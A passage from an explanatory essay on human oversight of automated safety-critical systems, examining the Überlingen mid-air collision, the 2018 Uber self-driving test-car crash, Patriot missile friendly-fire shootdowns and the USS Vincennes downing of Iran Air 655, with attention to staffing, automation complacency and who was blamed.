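Others in the control room that night included an assistant, five or six technicians, a system manager and an expert whom management had appointed to liaise between controllers and technicians. None of them had the job of watching the traffic. The controller did not know why the system manager and the expert were there, and mistook the expert for a technician. An assistant who knew of a mobile phone at the supervisor's desk did not mention it. Assistants generally avoided commenting on how controllers worked, because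 some controllers thought it was not their place.

Controllers in Karlsruhe, whose alert was working, caught the mistake. This second check failed because they could not reach the Zurich controller, who had to act on it. They tried 11 times to telephone Zurich, but the lines were down. When the lines came back, less than a minute before the collision, nobody told the Zurich controller, and he did not answer the calls. The Karlsruhe controllers could have broadcast a warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate with Zurich first.

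The case for a second controller is strong but incomplete. The BFU thought one person could have handled three aircraft safely, and a working visual alert would have warned the controller about two and a half minutes before the collision. That night, an alert might have helped as much as a colleague. But a colleague could also have helped with the telephones and the Airbus, and would still have been available when the technicians' change to the radar mode disabled the alert.

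BFU recommended that Zurich keep at least two controllers on active duty at all times, with more staff to cover breaks. It also wanted a third controller for approaches to Friedrichshafen, unless another Zurich unit took them over. The night shift would have been too small by that standard even if nobody had gone to rest.

### What only a priority rule could have changed

Thirty-six seconds before the collision, the Tupolev's crew had two contradictory instructions and needed to know which one to follow. Additional controllers in Zurich could not have told them, because nobody on the ground knew that the instructions conflicted.

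The existing guidance was inconsistent about what pilots should do when TCAS and a controller disagreed. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had warned against manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS advisory, but the warning was in an annex that dealt mainly with technical specifications. ICAO's operating procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement. The Tupolev's flight manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS, but elsewhere it ranked controllers' instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision and treated TCAS as an additional aid.

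A rule that put the controller first would not have solved the problem. The controller had given the Boeing no new instruction, so its captain would still have followed TCAS and descended towards the Tupolev. To prevent this, the rule would have had to keep pilots at their assigned height even when TCAS issued a command to climb or descend. TCAS would then be useless when it is most needed, which is when a controller has overlooked a conflict.

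In October 2002, BFU therefore recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller instructs otherwise. BFU proposed an exception for cases in which obeying TCAS would endanger the aircraft, but said pilots must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. ICAO now agrees that TCAS comes first, according to Code7700's *case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937*, a training page for pilots.

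Under this rule, pilots defer to an automated advisory, which researchers on automation bias usually warn against. Deferring is reasonable here because the crew has nothing better to check the advisory against. The two aircraft were closing at about 710 knots in the dark, and neither crew could judge the other aircraft's height or path by eye until the last few seconds. The drawback is that a second pilot has little chance of catching a mistaken advisory, so engineers have to find such faults beforehand.

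TCAS does not detect aircraft without a working transponder, and it cannot recommend a climb or descent if the other aircraft does not transmit its altitude. Warnings about hitting the ground or stalling take precedence over it. The rule also works only if both crews follow it.

TCAS could reverse its instructions during an encounter if a crew disobeyed them, but only if the aircraft had already swapped positions vertically and were more than 100 feet apart. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended at nearly the same altitude, so this condition was never met. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident, and Eurocontrol calculated that it would have reversed the instructions in time if the Boeing's crew had responded.

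The rule also gives the controller no information about what is happening. Controllers already had to stop changing an aircraft's path once its pilot reported a TCAS manoeuvre, but the report to Zurich came too late and the controller did not hear it. BFU asked ICAO to develop an automatic message to the ground. Such a message might have stopped the controller from repeating his instruction at 21:35:03, while the Tupolev's crew were still arguing about what to do.

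### Who answered for the staffing

BFU, which does not assign blame, named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS advisory. BFU also named deeper causes. The rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and the managers of Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, had for years tolerated leaving one controller alone at night.

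Zurich used to roster three controllers at night, so that two could work while the third rested. Staff shortages reduced the shift to two, but the long breaks continued, leaving one controller to work alone. During the day, Skyguide allowed this only if a supervisor checked the traffic frequently and a colleague nearby could help. The night shift met neither condition. Swiss authorities had questioned the arrangement after two near misses in daytime operations with one controller, and Skyguide had replied that it was common in other countries.

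Prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent manslaughter, and all of them denied responsibility, according to Swissinfo's *Charges brought against Skyguide staff* (2006). In September 2007 a court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four of them. It gave three managers 12-month suspended sentences and fined the fourth man, who according to DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) was in charge of the maintenance work. The managers had blamed the controllers' conduct, but the judge said none of the accused could excuse themselves by arguing that "another person could have prevented the disaster", according to The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision*.

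The court held that two controllers on duty could have avoided the collision, Swissinfo reported. The timeline supports this for the minutes before TCAS intervened. According to AVweb's *Four Managers at Swiss ATC Facility Convicted of Manslaughter*, the judge said that any one of the four convicted managers could have averted the accident by stopping the second controller from taking his break. The court acquitted that controller, who had followed a custom that his managers knew about and accepted.

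A different court, in Constance, had already ruled in July 2006 that the German state owed the Russian airline compensation, although Germany did not staff or run the control room. The judges held Germany liable because it had never validly transferred control of its airspace to the Swiss company, as DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006) describes.

Peter Nielsen, the controller who had been working alone, was not among the defendants because a Russian man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision had killed him.

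## The Uber test-car crash after the second operator was removed

Skyguide's managers tolerated long breaks that left one controller working alone. Uber openly made a similar reduction when it took the second employee out of its self-driving test cars in autumn 2017. About five months later, on 18 March 2018, one of those cars killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, 44, was alone in the car.

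The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had equipped with an experimental driving system. The system did all the driving on routes Uber had mapped. Vasquez had to watch the road and take over in an emergency, so Uber required her to hold her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake.

### Six seconds on Mill Avenue

The timings below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

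| Seconds before impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she has put her phone. |
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg. The system classifies her as a vehicle. |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The system switches between "vehicle" and "other" several times, then settles on "bicycle". It never predicts that she will cross the car's path. |
| 1.5 | The system locates her partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her. |
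| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and withholds braking for one second. |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks back at the road. |
| 0.2 | The delay ends. An alarm sounds, and the system plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel. |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph. |

Whenever the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber had trained its operators to watch for them.

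Uber's engineers had built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. But the car gave no alert when the delay began, although IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that it did. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to soften the impact.

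Removing the delay would not have been enough to prevent the collision, because the system also limited how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking force could build up. By a rough calculation, braking within those limits from 1.2 seconds before impact would still have left the car travelling at 30 to 35 mph when it hit Herzberg. The brakes themselves would have stopped or nearly stopped the car if the system had immediately applied the braking force that police measured on that road.

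An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg in plain view under the streetlights. The NTSB calculated that a driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped in time. The actual deadline was probably about half a second later, since the calculation seems to account for the time the car needed to stop but not for the shorter distance it covers while slowing down. Either way, a driver had two or three seconds to brake, and Vasquez spent most of that time looking down.

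### The event tagger

When Vasquez began training in summer 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The one in the driver's seat watched the road and was ready to take over. The other, called an "event tagger", sat in the front passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual, such as an unexpected manoeuvre.

Uber merged the two jobs in September and October 2017. It had installed a tablet on which an operator could record an event with one or two touches, and it told investigators that one person could now do both jobs. It also said the change allowed it to run more test cars. Vasquez had started as a tagger and switched to working alone on 25 October.

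The tablet made note-taking easier, but the driver had not previously had to take notes and now occasionally had to look away from the road to do it.

The tagger may have done more than the job title suggests. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* calls the second person a "co-pilot", who identified abnormal driving, called out road signs, helped with navigation and talked to the base. Neither description explicitly includes watching for pedestrians or checking that the driver was watching the road. Uber could therefore see the change as moving some clerical work to a tablet, while the NTSB concluded that it had removed a layer of safety.

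### What a tagger could have caught

A tagger might have seen Herzberg, but the passenger seat had no brake pedal, so the tagger would have had to shout. On the night of the crash, Vasquez braked about 1.7 seconds after she looked up. If the tagger had shouted one second after the end of the curve and Vasquez had reacted just as quickly, she would have braked about 2.7 seconds after the curve. That is slightly too late to stop but early enough to make the impact much slower. This estimate assumes that the tagger was not looking at the laptop.

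A colleague in the next seat would have noticed the phone far more easily, and would have had more than half an hour to say something. Vasquez put it in the console before she left the garage, and it streamed a television programme throughout her 39 minutes on public roads. She looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, or nearly 11 minutes in total. One look lasted 26.5 seconds, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same stretch of Mill Avenue. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

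It is harder to know whether the colleague would have spoken up. People working in pairs sometimes make less effort, as the Berlin experiments found, and two bored employees might have watched the programme together. But an operator who uses a phone is more likely to be reported with a colleague in the car, especially when the company encourages operators to report each other. Nobody reported Vasquez, who had been working without a partner for months by the time of the crash.

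### Cameras that nobody watched

Uber could have discovered the problem without a second person in the car. Each car had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the recordings. Investigators found no sign that anyone had looked at Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, retraining nine and dismissing nine. With so few checks, the true number of offenders was probably higher. The period includes months with two people in the car and months with one, and the NTSB doesn't break the cases down, so they can't show whether operators used their phones more once they were alone.

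They do show that Uber knew some operators were breaking the rule. The company usually checked the videos only after someone reported a possible violation. Taking the tagger out of the car removed the person best placed to make such a report, and Uber did not check the videos more often to compensate.

The automation had given Vasquez little reason to stay alert. She had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which means monitoring a system too little because it rarely fails. The phone was in place before she set off, so declining vigilance during the trip can't fully explain her behaviour. It looks more like a habit formed on earlier, uneventful trips.

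Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, thought Uber's managers had become complacent in the same way. In a statement attached to the report, he argued that they had dropped the second person because the tests were going so well.

### Automatic braking

The Volvo had a factory-installed system for detecting pedestrians and braking. Uber switched it off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the car's brake module could not prioritize conflicting commands.

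Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before it. Even with no response from the driver, the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of the 20 variations. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Volvo had an interest in the result, and its simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, ran a physical test with the same model at the same speed and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down substantially before hitting it.

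This is better evidence than anyone has for the tagger. At 1.4 seconds before impact, two people would not have had time for even a short exchange, but automatic brakes could still have done nearly all that was needed to avoid the collision. If Uber could have added only one safeguard for those last seconds, it should have chosen the automatic brakes.

Uber had reason to worry about false alarms. A car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, and other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous year and a half, though the NTSB does not say how many of those collisions followed sudden braking. Uber removed the delay after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, so this is weak evidence of how the car would behave at 45 mph.

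Automatic braking also protects only against dangers that engineers have designed it to recognise. Uber's own software had failed to handle a pedestrian outside a crosswalk, which is a common hazard. A human lookout is useful mainly for the cases that engineers missed, and an experimental car has many of them.

### Watching the operator's eyes

After the crash, Uber installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver has looked away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. Such a camera is much cheaper than a second employee.

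The chime alone might not have saved Herzberg. Vasquez looked down six seconds before impact. If the chime had sounded after three seconds, she would have had less than two seconds to look up and brake fully, about as long as she actually took. If it had sounded after five seconds, she would already have been looking up.

But the alert would also have sounded repeatedly earlier in the trip. In the last three minutes, seven of her looks away from the road lasted at least three seconds. During her 26.5-second look away, the system would have sent a report to a supervisor, who would have had more than 20 minutes to call her in. This assumes that the supervisor read reports during the shift, but Uber described the system as a coaching tool.

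A second operator may get bored or keep quiet to protect a friend, and a camera avoids both problems. But a camera would not have flagged the Berlin students who looked over every circuit board and still missed defects.

### Two people again

Uber stopped testing after the crash and resumed in Pittsburgh in December 2018 with two people, now called "mission specialists", in every car. The one in the driver's seat only had to watch the road and take over when necessary. The one in the passenger seat recorded events on the tablet and monitored the road and the driving system as a backup.

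The second monitor sat in the same seat as the tagger but had a different job. Uber had made watching the road an explicit duty and trained the pairs to communicate. It also limited each person to four hours a shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two. The second monitor still had to take notes, and Skitka's experiments with busy co-pilots suggest that note-taking could interfere with monitoring.

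Nobody can tell how much the second person contributed to safety after that, because Uber had changed almost everything else at the same time. Volvo's automatic braking stayed on, the software stored pedestrians' past positions, a new camera monitored the driver, and the route was a one-mile loop with a 25 mph limit.

Pennsylvania adopted a similar division by speed in 2018. Its guidance asks for a second person in test cars on roads with limits above 25 mph, unless the company can show that a lone driver has had enhanced training. By November 2019, every company testing in the state was using two people, according to the NTSB. A speed threshold is easy to enforce, but higher speeds don't always make a second person more useful. A faster car needs more distance to stop, so a second person can help more by spotting hazards far ahead, but when a hazard appears suddenly, the pair has even less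 time to talk.

### Who took the blame

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

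Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, sent the case to Yavapai County because they had previously worked with Uber on a public safety campaign (Jones Day, 2019). The county attorney there, Polk (2019), returned the case to Maricopa, writing that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but giving no further reasons.

Maricopa County prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Shepardson, 2023, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*). Because she accepted a plea agreement, no jury weighed her conduct against the company's. In the Swiss case, by contrast, a court convicted managers for letting a controller work alone.

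The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases like this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, even if that person had little control over it. This protects the system and the company that built it. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

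In the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers relied on the operator to deal with emergencies that their system would not handle, but the system did not warn her until 0.2 seconds before impact. The company had also turned off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, removed the second operator and not watched the in-car videos. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation.

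One objection is that Vasquez broke a clear rule. Her three weeks of training had covered pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks, and she knew that Uber prohibited phones, a ban repeated on posters next to the drivers' lounge. Although she couldn't control the software, she could control whether she used her phone. If she had been watching the road, she would have had two or three seconds to respond, which the car didn't use.

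That reply is convincing about Vasquez but doesn't clear Uber. The company had already caught 18 people breaking the same rule, so it had good reason to expect another operator to break it. It then arranged its tests so that the rule was one of the last things protecting people like Herzberg. Vasquez can deserve her conviction and still have taken more of the blame than her part in the decisions justified. Elish's idea is more useful for explaining who got punished than for deciding whether Vasquez was negligent.

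### Cars with nobody inside

Some companies now run driverless taxis with no operator in the car. People at a remote centre help when a car gets stuck. Arizona's rules at the time of Uber's tests already allowed someone to direct a car from outside. According to the NTSB, California requires companies that test cars without an operator inside to monitor each car's status remotely and continuously.

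A remote assistant could not be expected to prevent a crash like the one in Tempe. The assistant would have to notice the danger on a video feed, understand it and send a command within two or three seconds, possibly while dealing with another car. The car therefore has to handle emergencies itself. The assistant can help once the car has stopped, for instance by confirming that it may drive around a blocked lane.

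The number of assistants a fleet needs then depends on how often cars ask for help and how long they can safely wait. In a hypothetical fleet of 100 cars, each car needs one minute of help per hour, at random times. The requests add up to 100 minutes of work every hour, which is more than one assistant can handle. With three assistants, the cars needing help would outnumber them about 9 percent of the time, and with five, less than 1 percent of the time.

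The calculation assumes that the requests are unrelated. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights across a city, dozens of cars may need help at the same time, and five assistants will be nearly as overwhelmed as three.

These assistants share the workload, but they don't check each other unless the company arranges it. If each request goes to one person, it is clear who answered, but a wrong answer may reach the car unchecked. A company could require a second person to confirm risky answers, such as permission to pass a stopped school bus. A car already stopped in a safe place can usually wait for that confirmation.

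## Missile defence crews with minutes or seconds to decide

Unlike a remote assistant helping a stopped taxi, a missile battery's crew usually can't wait for a second opinion, because the target may be approaching at several miles a minute. If they hold fire against a real missile, people on their own side may die, but firing by mistake may kill the crew of a friendly aircraft.

### Consent and veto

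The US Army's Patriot system, which defends an area against aircraft and missiles, can be supervised by consent or by veto. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who first worked on the system in the late 1970s, describes both modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, which is supervision by consent, Patriot tracks a target, recommends a shot and waits for an operator to authorise it. In automatic mode, which is supervision by veto, it fires unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight.

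| | Consent | Veto |
| --- | --- | --- |
| If nobody acts | The system holds fire | The system fires |
| Time the crew has to judge | Until the last moment at which a launch would still work | Until the system fires, plus any time in which the missile can still be aborted |
| Work for each target | One approval | None, unless the system is wrong |
| Result of a slow or inattentive crew | An attack gets through | A friendly aircraft may be shot down |

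A crew can have less time to veto a shot than to approve one, because a system that doesn't need approval may fire as soon as it is ready. But approving each shot takes more work when there are many targets. Suppose a crew has 60 seconds and each approval takes ten. They can approve six shots, so if 12 missiles arrive together, six get through even if the crew makes no mistakes. With a veto, the battery can fire at all 12, but a person who checks them all first has only five seconds for each.

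Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly. When the Army introduced Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But in the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi ballistic missiles came too fast for people to manage each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic. Hawley writes that the Army trusted that mode too much after the war, and that he warned against this in 1992 without success.

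### A Tornado over Kuwait

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry.

Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar. It relied on the target's flight path and its failure to answer an electronic request for identification. The programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, so they also fit an aircraft coming in to land. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, and nothing in the cockpit warned its crew.

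In a Patriot battery, a junior officer and an enlisted assistant normally sit at two consoles in a control van. That night the crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide. They requested identification, got no answer and fired, as their rules for self-defence allowed.

The crew had few other ways to check the symbol. They hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. A third person in the van would have been looking at the same symbol,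 but someone at headquarters might have known that a British aircraft was returning.

Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado too, since the inquiry believed that the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a crew that waits for a real anti-radiation missile to change course may not survive. The decision to fire was hardly a commission error in the strict sense, because the crew had little information in the van that contradicted the computer.

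In the British account, the crew launched the missile, while Hawley attributes the shooting to reliance on automatic mode. The difference may have mattered little in practice, because a crew that has to approve a shot within a minute, and has been taught that the system is right, will usually approve it.

### An order to get ready

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted a second check before each shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so no battery could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

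The arrangement appeared to require human consent, but it failed within weeks. Radar interference produced a track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who coordinated several batteries, ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director only meant to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18, and the jet's pilot died.

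This was an automation surprise, and dividing the work between two places made it more likely. The director gave the order to make the launchers ready, but the mode was set in the batteries, and he either didn't know about it or had forgotten. One person who had set the mode and also controlled the launchers might have remembered that making them ready would start a shot.

An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the director for not aborting the missile. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and that the crews in both shootings had done what their training and commanders had taught them to do.

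The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its specific approval. Hawley notes that getting approval often takes longer than the time available to engage a ballistic missile. The change protected friendly aircraft but largely took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, so the consequences of the delay remain unknown.

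### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in the 2003 Iraq war a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and destroyed at least eight. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same month, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles.

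With so many friendly flights, even a very accurate classifier produces a worrying share of false targets. If it mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, there would be about four false targets alongside nine real ones, and nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. Crews who trusted the system every time would therefore have been right in nine of the 11 engagements but would still have killed three allied airmen.

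The Board found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for this war. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It also recommended fixing the identification system, which had performed badly in exercises for years, and improving links between batteries and other air defences.

More control helps only if operators know when to use it. Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is in. The Army reduced crews' training and experience after 1991. After 2003 it taught them to question the computer's classifications but did not make their training much longer, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

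Hawley had an interest in seeing his own warning proved right, but the British inquiry and the Board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system. The general in charge of air defence training, who asked for the Army's study of the shootings, found the same. He worried about "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*.

### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

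On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. Unlike the Patriot crews, its crew had a computer that tracked the aircraft correctly. The ship's Aegis system recorded its radar data and many of the crew's console actions, so investigators could compare what people said with what their displays showed. Their findings are in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

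The Vincennes was operating by consent, and only the captain, Will Rogers, and one other officer could release weapons. Around them in a dark room, more than a dozen people tracked aircraft, identified them, sent warnings or passed on reports. The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats, one of its guns had jammed, and a hard turn at 30 knots threw books and loose equipment to the floor.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
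| --- | --- |
| 06:47 | Flight 655 takes off, 27 minutes late, from an airport that Iran's air force also uses. The ship's radar detects it 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy". |
| 06:50 | The identification supervisor sees a military code and announces a possible F-14 fighter. |
| 06:51 | The ship tells the task force commander that it intends to fire at 20 miles. An officer stands up and says the aircraft may be a commercial flight. The captain raises a hand to acknowledge him. |
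| 06:52 | The aircraft passes the 20-mile mark. The captain holds fire. |
| About 06:53:45 | The altitude reports reaching the captain have been correct until now. A petty officer then starts reporting that the aircraft is descending. |
| 06:54:05 | The captain turns the firing key. |
| 06:54:43 | Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet. It has been climbing since take-off. |

The captain learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he fired. He wanted to fire before it came much closer than ten miles, partly because Iranian aircraft carried missiles with a range of up to 13 miles. The crew had warned it repeatedly by radio and received no reply.

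### How one person's mistake became the team's

The F-14 report probably came from a real signal. The supervisor had pointed his identification equipment at the airport, and the equipment didn't automatically follow the airliner as it moved away. He may have picked up the code of a military aircraft on the ground. That code appeared only once, while the ship's main system showed only the airliner's civilian code. But by then another operator had added the label "F-14" to the track on the large screens, and anyone who saw it there had no reason to know that it rested on a single reading.

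The false descent is harder to explain. The petty officer coordinated information about aircraft, and his own console showed the altitude rising. But he used every gap on the internal voice circuit to report that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, because he feared that the gunboats were distracting his seniors. By the end he was reportedly shouting. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening rejects information that doesn't fit. They reached this view afterwards, so it is plausible but untested.

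The report of a descent then went to the captain's air-warfare officer, who sat beside the captain. His console also showed the true altitude, but he didn't look at it. He told investigators that the data meant nothing to him "because I reacted to people", and that he had worked with these people before and found them reliable. He told the captain as a fact that the aircraft was descending. The captain was following the gunboats on a large screen that could not show live altitudes, so he relied on his officer.

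Three other crew members believed that the aircraft was descending, but investigators couldn't establish whether they had reached that view independently. Four matching reports are much stronger evidence if they are independent. Suppose each person reports correctly nine times in ten, and the captain initially thinks a climb and a descent are equally likely. One report of a descent makes the odds 9 to 1 in its favour. Four independent reports make them 6,561 to 1. If three people are repeating the first, the captain hears four reports but the odds are still 9 to 1.

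The captain had also moved his best air-warfare officer into the seat beside him, and a less experienced officer had taken over that man's usual post. The crew was no smaller, but General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, concluded that the change had removed a double check on the reports. The captain had adopted "command by negation", under which subordinates act on their own judgement unless he objects. This is supervision by veto applied to people, and it has the same weakness, because he could overrule a report only if he had a reason to doubt it.

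The officer who correctly suggested a commercial flight said so once and got a raised hand in reply, but nobody checked further. Airlines train a first officer to keep trying until the captain has understood. Two sailors on the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, also identified the aircraft as an ordinary Iranian passenger flight. One recalled that they had told the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who didn't remember hearing it.

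The crew of the Vincennes repeated the false report in their message to headquarters after the shooting. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The ship's data tapes later showed that this was wrong.

### Would the right altitude have stopped the shot?

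The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the last report of a rapid descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely that the altitude determined the captain's decision, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and the captain had other reasons to suspect it.

The captain had already held fire once, at 20 miles, because the aircraft was giving off none of the radar signals he expected from a fighter. He was still weighing evidence, so a report of a steady climb might have made him hesitate again. But he wouldn't have waited much longer with the aircraft at nine miles. A correct altitude report would have improved the airliner's chances, though nobody can say by how much.

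The crew had time to check the first false report, which came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire. A glance at the air-warfare officer's console would have taken a second or two. Crowe recommended that a senior air-warfare officer confirm important reports, especially those that change the crew's understanding of the situation just before the captain fires. He also wanted the Navy to consider showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. With that display, the captain would not have depended on spoken reports. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Vincennes and Patriot shootings to argue that the way armed forces buy and develop software contributes to such accidents.

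The Navy disciplined nobody. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that investigators had faulted one officer for not verifying what he told the captain. Crist's review had mentioned an administrative censure, but the defence secretary asked for its withdrawal in a memorandum in the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The secretary and Crowe said that the mistakes were not due to negligence and that Iran shared the blame, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. The captain had explained his decision, but he did not lose his command over it.

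### Training teams to need fewer questions

Crist had suggested that the Navy study how stress affects crews on ships like the Vincennes. In 1990 the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which tested new displays and ways of training teams.

In one of its experiments, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty tried to reduce the effort teams needed to coordinate. They trained teams of naval officers to recognise signs of stress and to offer information before anyone asked for it. In a second version of the training, the leader also gave the team short, regular summaries of the situation. A control group received neither version. All the teams handled simulated air-defence scenarios before and after.

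The trained teams improved significantly and did better than the control group. Their members also offered more information for each request, which suggests that the training worked as the researchers intended. The experiment shows that practice can reduce the effort team members need to communicate. But it took place in a simulator, so it can't show how much of the gain would carry over to real combat.

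Offering information without being asked only partly solves the Vincennes problem, because the petty officer was already doing so and his information was wrong. A team that anticipates well can spread a false report faster than one that has to ask. The leader's summaries might help by giving everyone else a chance to object, but only if somebody checks them against an instrument.

In another of the programme's methods, an instructor guides teams through a review of their own exercises, covering how they exchanged information, how clearly they spoke, how they backed each other up and who took the lead. Backing each other up includes correcting a colleague's mistake, which is closer to what the air-warfare officer failed to do.

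### Whether to add another person before firing

One person could not have done all the work aboard the Vincennes. The captain was directing a gun battle and two other warships, his crew was controlling a helicopter, and an Iranian patrol aircraft was approaching from the west. Different people could also draw on different evidence, including radar, identification codes, the aircraft's radio signals and the airline timetable. These sources can contradict each other, which is a good reason to have a team.

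The extra people aboard the USS Vincennes helped less once their views depended on the same rumour. The Navy had warned them of a possible attack over the holiday weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, where the airliner had taken off. Everyone expected a fighter, so they took a single stray identification code as confirmation. The internal voice circuit was crowded and failing, so anyone with doubts had to raise them over orders about the gunboats. A senior officer made matters worse by accepting a junior's report without checking it, the reverse of the more familiar problem of juniors deferring to seniors.

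Seeking approval from a more distant authority added little. The task force commander agreed to the shot on condition that the Vincennes warn the aircraft first, but he had no time to verify the ship's report, so his approval rested on the same mistake.

Adding an approver also has a drawback, even when the approver is independent. Suppose each of two officers would approve 10 percent of shots at friendly aircraft and refuse 10 percent of shots at real attackers.

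| Who must approve | Friendly aircraft fired on | Real attackers not fired on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One officer | 10% | 10% |
| Both, if their errors are independent | 1% | 19% |
| Both, with high dependence | 5.5% | 14.5% |

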